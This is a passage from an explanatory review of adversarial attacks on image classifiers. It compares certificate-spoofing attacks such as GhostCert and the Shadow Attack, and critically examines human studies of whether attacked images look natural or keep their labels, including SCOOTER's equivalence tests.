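Vo and colleagues also ran GhostCert on the two photographs that gave the Shadow Attack's norms of 13.28 and 12.94, so both attacks can be compared with the minimum distance, R₁ + R₂. The originals have certified radii R₁ of 0.40 and 0.58, and R₂ is the spoofed radius. The last column spreads the perturbation evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values. The average change in grey levels, the steps of the 0–255 scale, is then

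255 · ‖δ‖₂ / √150,528 ≈ 0.657 · ‖δ‖₂

| Photograph and attack | Spoofed radius | ‖δ‖₂ | R₁ + R₂ | ‖δ‖₂ as a multiple of the minimum | Grey levels per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, Shadow Attack | 1.14 | 13.28 | 1.54 | 8.6 | 8.7 |
| First, GhostCert | 1.23 | 4 | 1.63 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Second, Shadow Attack | 1.23 | 12.94 | 1.81 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| Second, GhostCert | 1.23 | 6 | 1.81 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

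GhostCert needs less than a third of the norm on the first photograph and less than half on the second. But its changes are uneven because they stay inside the mask. If the mask covered a quarter of the first photograph, the average change inside the mask would be about 5.3 levels instead of 2.6.

The radii are less useful for comparing the attacks. Three of the four equal 1.23, the maximum for 1,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.5, so all 1,000 copies must have received the wrong label. The remaining radius, 1.14, corresponds to 998 votes out of 1,000, so GhostCert's "higher" certificate on the first photograph reflects a difference of two copies. With more copies, the radii could rise further, and so could the minimum distances.

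The conversion also shows that the certificate covers only small changes, since a radius of 1.23 corresponds to an average change of 0.8 grey levels. Changing every colour value by one level has an l2 norm of 1.52, which is outside the certified ball. The attack that produced the certificate changed the image by more than three times the certified radius, which is still an average of under three levels.

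Cullen and colleagues had said that attacked images might tend to have smaller certificates because they often lie close to a decision boundary, but stressed that no theory supports this. GhostCert's results are a strong argument against using the certified radius to detect attacks. When the attack changed the first photograph's label to a wrong one, its radius tripled, from 0.40 to 1.23.

### The strongest defence and later work

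Vo and colleagues consider DensePure the most effective of the three defences. GhostCert's untargeted success rate against it ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on the settings, and the radii it spoofed were no larger than the Shadow Attack's. DensePure may be more effective because its diffusion model removes part of the perturbation along with the noise. But the ranking depends on the attack, since the Shadow Attack succeeded on 30% to 65% of images against DensePure and about 40% against the ensemble. The results for DensePure also leave out targeted attacks and σ = 1.0, the tests in which the attacks differed most against the other two defences.

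By October 2026, certified mistakes had also come up in research on patch attacks, where the attacker may change anything within a small square but nothing outside it. *MRCert* (2026) warns that if a defence mislabels the unaltered image, an attacker can craft a patched version that gets a certificate for a wrong label. The paper therefore measures how well a defence certifies both clean images and images that already contain a patch. On ImageNet, MRCert's guaranteed score for patched images is 8.2% higher than that of VOT, a rival defence, for 16-pixel patches and 3.5% higher for 32-pixel patches. For clean images, it is 6.9% higher at the smaller patch size but 1.7% lower at the larger.

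Such a guarantee holds only if the attacker changes no pixels outside the square. A 16-by-16-pixel patch covers 256 pixels, fewer than the smallest outlined region that GhostCert may alter, and GhostCert combines five regions.

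## What people notice in attacked images (2024 to 2026)

Calling an attacked image "imperceptible" can mean that people still give it its original label (label preservation), or that someone who sees only the attacked image takes it for an ordinary photograph (naturalness). The strictest meaning is that someone who sees the attacked image beside the original can't tell them apart.

An image can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a colour photograph of a cat is converted to black and white, it still shows a cat and may look like an ordinary black-and-white picture, but anyone can tell it from the original. A cat photograph with heavy speckle still shows a cat but doesn't look natural. Replacing the cat photograph with one of a dog gives an image that looks natural but has the wrong label. Only passing the side-by-side test guarantees passing the other two, because an image that nobody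 can tell from the original must also have the same label and look just as natural.

Four recent studies showed people attacked images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people still gave attacked images their original labels. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) and *SCOOTER* tested naturalness by showing people single images and asking whether someone had altered them. Vo and colleagues asked people which of two attacked images looked more natural. Sen and colleagues had shown people attacked images next to the originals in 2019, but none of these four studies did.

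### Labels at the standard cap

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues found reason to doubt that CIFAR-10 images keep their labels at the usual l-infinity cap of 8/255. The studies of 2018 to 2020 had given no reason to doubt this. Bartoldson's team had trained the most robust CIFAR-10 network of its time, but AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, still made it mislabel 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled those 2,629 attacked images and marked each answer as confident or not. The three people later also labelled the unaltered versions.

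On average, the people gave the original label to about 1,675 of the attacked images (64%), and GPT-4 did so for 44%. To estimate accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would label all of the other 7,371 images correctly, because the network had. That gives 90.46% for people and 85.31% for GPT-4. The human figure is optimistic because nobody checked those 7,371 images.

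Some of the human errors have nothing to do with the attack. The network mislabels about 630 test images even when they are unaltered, so the 2,629 include many pictures that are hard to begin with. The labellers' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the unaltered ones. If that means percentage points, they got about 89% of the unaltered versions right, and the attack caused roughly 660 of their errors. Those errors account for 6.6 of the 9.5 points by which they fall short of a perfect score, and they would have got the rest wrong anyway.

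Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or one did so with confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For about 280 of these (39%), most labellers made the same wrong choice as the network. If the true label is the one people give, the network was right about these images, but the benchmark scored it as wrong. Tramèr and colleagues had shown on MNIST that a norm ball can contain such images, but only with a far larger cap. Most of the other invalid images showed nothing clear. The rule uses only the answers to the attacked versions, so a few of the 727 may have been unclear before the attack.

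The panel was very small, with only three team members, and they knew what the study was for. The count of 727 could easily change with other labellers. But the drop from unaltered to attacked images was at least 21% for each of the three, so one careless labeller is unlikely to explain it.

How readily attacked images fool people also depends on the network being attacked. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work which found that attacks on robust networks produce images that fool people more readily. A robust network relies more on features that people also use, so an attack has to change those features to succeed. The 90.46% figure therefore describes how people do on images aimed at this one network. It isn't a fixed human ceiling for CIFAR-10, since attacking a still more robust network might produce images that people find harder.

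Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of synthetic data, fitted curves to the results, and predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% even with unlimited computation. They stress that the human estimate is also near 90%, and argue that both numbers reflect the share of images that the attack spoils. They may be right, but the match is less meaningful because the human estimate depends on the untested assumption about the 7,371 images and on which network AutoAttack targeted.

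### The gap between networks and people

As of April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the 2024 network first for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on unaltered images. Bunzel reports 75.28% for the leaderboard's most robust model, but that is the AutoAttack result for MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the same network after training. A gradient attack adapted to that operation reduced MeanSparse's accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's, so RobustBench ranked it second.

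The best network is about 17 points behind the human estimate. Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the network to 79.49% and people to 96.46%, but the gap stays at about 17 points because both did badly on those images. Invalid images are therefore a reason not to expect 100% on this benchmark, but they don't explain why networks do worse than people.

The comparison also favours people because AutoAttack searched for images that fool the network, and the people then labelled those images. Nobody searched for images within 8/255 that would fool the three people, and Bartoldson and colleagues state that their figures don't describe how people would do under an attack designed to fool them.

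### Noticing noise in a single photograph

Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 people, recruited through the online platform Prolific, whether 224-by-224-pixel photographs of birds had been perturbed. The perturbations came from attacks on one of two standard networks. Each participant first saw an unaltered image with a strongly perturbed one, then another unaltered image with a barely perturbed one. They then judged 50 images, one at a time. These were ten photographs, each shown unaltered and attacked with ε at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

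At 8/255, people recognised more than 80% of the attacked images as perturbed. They recognised a majority at 4/255 and missed nearly all of them at 1/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that perturbations of 8/255 may be too noticeable for an attack to truly succeed, and that small perturbations are more dangerous wherever a human operator can step in.

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a participant who always answers "perturbed" will detect every perturbed image. Redgrave and Czajka plot both but discuss only the detections. The participants also had advantages that an ordinary viewer lacks. They had just seen what the noise looks like, knew that some images contained it, and saw the same bird up to five times, so they could compare versions from memory. The 80% is probably close to the best that untrained people can do with single images, and a busy moderator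 would notice less.

The survey had no question about what kind of bird participants saw, so it can't show whether the labels were still correct. Visible noise at 8/255 is not an objection to a benchmark of the kind Goodfellow defended, which needs only that the class stays the same. The 727 invalid CIFAR-10 images are a more serious objection, but they are only 32 pixels square, and a cap that makes some images invalid at that size may be harmless at 224 pixels square.

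The survey's results don't apply to the Shadow Attack either. The perturbations are similar in size, since noise that changes every value of such a photograph by the full 8 steps has an l2 norm of about 12.2, and the two published Shadow Attack perturbations have norms of roughly 13. But Sen and colleagues found that people tolerate an even change of contrast at about four times the norm at which they notice noise, so a smooth perturbation with a norm of 13 could be much less obvious than noise with a norm of 12.

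### How SCOOTER tests an attack

Attacks without a pixel norm need human testing more than most, because no cap limits how odd the result may look. *SCOOTER* offers a standard procedure for this, and its developers used it on six such attacks with 346 participants, between 50 and 74 for each attack. They first wrote down what an unrestricted adversarial example has to be:

- People's most common label for the attacked image is the same as for the original.
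- The network, which labelled the original correctly, gives the attacked image another label.
- People rate the attacked image as about as real as an unaltered one, within a stated tolerance.

The study measured the network's errors and the realism ratings. It included no task in which people named the object, so it is only an assumption that the attacked images kept their original labels.

Participants had to pass a colour-vision test and then pick out the altered photograph in at least five of six pairs. Those who passed rated 106 images one at a time, from −2 for "definitely modified" to +2 for "definitely real". Fifty were unaltered ImageNet photographs, fifty came from one of the attacks, and six were attention checks. The two sets of fifty were drawn independently at random, so on average a participant saw both versions of about one picture.

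An ordinary significance test can't show that two sets of images look equally real. It assumes that there is no difference and looks for evidence against this, so a study may find nothing simply because it had too few participants. The SCOOTER team therefore used an equivalence test, which starts from the opposite assumption. Let D be the mean rating of the real images minus the mean rating of the attacked ones. An attack passes only if the data rule out both

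D ≤ −0.2 and D ≥ 0.2

each at the 5% level. This amounts to requiring that the 90% confidence interval for D lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

Suppose D is 0.1 and the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.25. The attack doesn't pass, because a gap of 0.25 is still plausible. With four times as much data the interval might shrink to between 0.025 and 0.175, and the attack would pass. It would pass even though an ordinary test would now report a significant difference, since the difference is too small to matter by the chosen standard. (The actual calculation uses a statistical model that allows for differences between raters and between pictures.)

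The margin of 0.2 comes from simulation. The team drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments and calculated each group's average rating of the real images. In the experiment with the widest spread, these averages ran from 0.75 to 1.11, within 0.2 of the overall mean of 0.92. The margin covers the differences among these simulated groups, but it is probably too narrow to cover the variation that comes from who happens to take part, because groups of 50 drawn from 74 people share most of their members. It also isn't based on how big a difference would matter to a viewer.

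### Six attacks, six failures

Three of the attacks change colours. The other three use a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. DiffAttack and ACA alter the model's internal description of the picture instead of its pixels. AdvPP has the model generate an image that stays close to the original in content, while steering it towards a wrong label. The success rate in the table is the share of 2,966 photographs for which the attack made the network give a wrong label:

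| Attack | What it does to the picture | Success rate | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Shifts hue and saturation everywhere | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Recolours chosen regions with a colourisation network | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolours regions with colours common for such objects | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
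| DiffAttack | Alters background edges and textures | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Sharpens edges, deforms parts of the background | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Generates a new image loosely based on the original | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. A failed test alone doesn't prove that an attack is visible, because a study that is too small also fails. But sample size doesn't explain these failures. The p-value for D ≥ 0.2 was 1.000 for every attack, so the reverse test, for a gap larger than 0.2, would give a p-value below 0.001. The choice of margin hardly matters, because even AdvPP, which had the smallest gap, would need a margin above 1.1 to pass, more than a quarter of the scale.

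SemanticAdv, the colour shift that Hosseini and Poovendran introduced in 2018, is the oldest and simplest of the six attacks. Its images often had a slightly greyish tint, whereas the other colour attacks left bright patches. They received a mean rating of −1.06, better than four newer attacks received but still at about "probably modified". This doesn't contradict Hosseini and Poovendran's view that people would still name the object correctly, since people can recognise a dog in a photograph even if its blue colour makes the image obviously fake.

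ACA's images may no longer match their original labels. *SCOOTER* reports that ACA produces entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object in an abstract form. Yet ACA's gap is the second smallest of the six. An attack can score well on realism by producing an image far from the original, and only a question about the label would detect this.

The ratings of the real photographs also varied, averaging between 0.92 and 1.03 in four of the experiments but 0.72 with ACA and 0.59 with AdvPP, though the photographs all came from the same collection. People who had to find subtle alterations became suspicious of ordinary photographs, and took about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. The rating of an attacked image therefore depends partly on what else a person sees in the same session, so it is better to compare attacks by the gap between the ratings of real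 and attacked images than by the raw score.

### What the choice of network did to the images

All six attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which was the most robust network of that design on RobustBench for ImageNet at an l-infinity cap of 4/255. Adversarial training makes small perturbations less effective, so a successful attack usually had to change the image more than it would against an ordinary network. SCOOTER argues that any image that fools such a network must exceed the usual norm bounds, which would make the test realistic and demanding. That claim is slightly too strong, because adversarial training doesn't rule out successful small perturbations.

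Using a robust network as the target probably made the attacks look worse than in the papers that introduced them. The bright patches from cAdv and Natural Color Fool were less pronounced in those papers, and SCOOTER suggests this is because its target was harder to fool and the original papers chose flattering sample images. SCOOTER also used only photographs that the network classified correctly with high confidence, which may have forced the attacks to make even larger changes. The results are good evidence that these six attacks are visible when used on a robust network, but they don't show whether the same attacks could go unnoticed against an undefended one.

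The instructions also made detection easier by telling participants to rate greyscale pictures, unusual colouring and unusually sharp edges as modified, and a leaderboard rewarded correct ratings. Someone scrolling through holiday photographs would assume many such images had been filtered. SCOOTER measures whether an alert person can tell that an image has been edited, which is a stricter standard than whether the image would raise suspicion in practice.

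In the team's results, the attacks that fooled the network more often tended to look less natural. Natural Color Fool succeeded most often and had the worst naturalness rating, while AdvPP succeeded least often and had the best. Across all six attacks, the rank correlation between success rate and mean rating is −0.83, where −1 would be an exact reversal. The team nevertheless concludes that the two don't correlate. Six attacks are too few to be sure of a trade-off, but one would be expected if fooling a robust network takes large changes.

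### Automatic measures against human ratings

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, so a reliable automatic score would be useful. *SCOOTER* computed eight common automatic scores and combined them by giving each attack points for its rank on each one. Natural Color Fool came first with 31 of a possible 40 points, although people had rated it last. AdvPP and ACA, which had the two smallest gaps in the human ratings, took the bottom two places with 17 and 11 points. *SCOOTER* calls this almost the direct opposite of the human ranking. That is true of the top and bottom places, but the three attacks in the middle ranked roughly the same in both.

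Unequal sample sizes may explain part of the reversal. Seven of the eight measures compare whole collections of images, and the collections differed greatly in size. Natural Color Fool succeeded on about 2,700 photographs and AdvPP on about 240. The Fréchet distance, which compares the average and spread of a network's activations over two collections, tends to be larger when one collection is small. It was 147 for Natural Color Fool and 1,865 for AdvPP, and across all six attacks it mostly falls as the number of images rises. If the team used every successful image for each attack, as seems likely, scores on this measure may have depended as much on how often an attack fooled the network as on how realistic its images were.

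The eighth measure, TOPIQ, compares each attacked image with its original, and its ranking was closer to the human one. For individual images, though, its correlation with people's ratings rarely exceeded 0.3 and was near zero for three of the attacks. The team tried 14 similar measures, and none was more consistent. Laidlaw and colleagues found a much higher correlation for LPIPS, but they averaged over whole attacks, and their participants also saw the original. There is no particular reason to expect distance from the original to predict whether a picture looks edited to someone who has never seen the original.

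In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) studied attacks that limit the l1 norm, the sum of all absolute changes, and added a cap on how much any single value may change. With caps of at most 32/255, the attacks on ordinary networks kept a median of 97% of their success while the largest change fell by a median of 80%. On ImageNet, some of the capped images also had lower scores on LPIPS and DISTS, another learned image distance. Shirian and colleagues claim only that the measured distortion is lower, which they say doesn't establish that people can't see the change or would prefer the image.

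The SCOOTER team also had GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, rate the images on the same scale, for under $5 per attack. It rated 96% of the real photographs positively and at least 87% of the images from four of the attacks negatively. It failed on AdvPP, rating only 29% of the images negatively. Its mean rating for that attack was +0.50, compared with −0.52 from people. A model like this can cheaply screen out plainly visible attacks, but people still have to check any attack that gets past it.

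### The Shadow Attack against GhostCert

SCOOTER did not test the Shadow Attack. The only human data on its images come from Vo and colleagues, who compared them with images from GhostCert, their own attack. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw pairs, one image from each attack in random order, and chose the more natural one. There were ten pairs for each of GhostCert's l2 limits, including one with an obvious manipulation that served to catch careless answers. Vo and colleagues also dropped anyone who finished in under a minute, which left nearly 50 participants at the smallest and at the largest limit. The share of choices that went to GhostCert was:

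| l2 limit | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostCert chosen | 74% | 69% | 58% | 60% | 62% |

People preferred GhostCert at every limit, and more clearly when its changes were small. At each limit, fifty people judged the same nine pairs, so their roughly 450 choices aren't independent. If they were, even 58% would be well above chance. But a few photographs that suited one attack could move the result by several points, so the differences between 58%, 60% and 62% are too small to interpret. Vo and colleagues also don't say whether the Shadow Attack's images had to respect the same limit. If they came from the original version, with norms around 13, the comparison at a limit of 2 was very uneven.

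Vo and colleagues treat the result as a measure of both naturalness and imperceptibility. But a forced choice between two attacks can't show that either is imperceptible, because participants have to choose one even if both look fake. If the Shadow Attack's images had a heavy smudge, most people would choose GhostCert's images whether those were faintly smudged or flawless. A result of 50% would be just as ambiguous, because participants would split evenly whether both attacks' images were flawless or equally bad.

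The GhostCert study did not include unaltered photographs for comparison. Xu and colleagues had paired each D²B image with its original, so an even split would have meant that people could not tell them apart. The 74% for GhostCert supports the claim that its images look better than the Shadow Attack's, but does not show how good either looks.

No one asked the workers what the images showed, so no one has yet measured how often the Shadow Attack's images keep their original label. Most very likely do, because a gentle change in shading rarely makes one object look like another.
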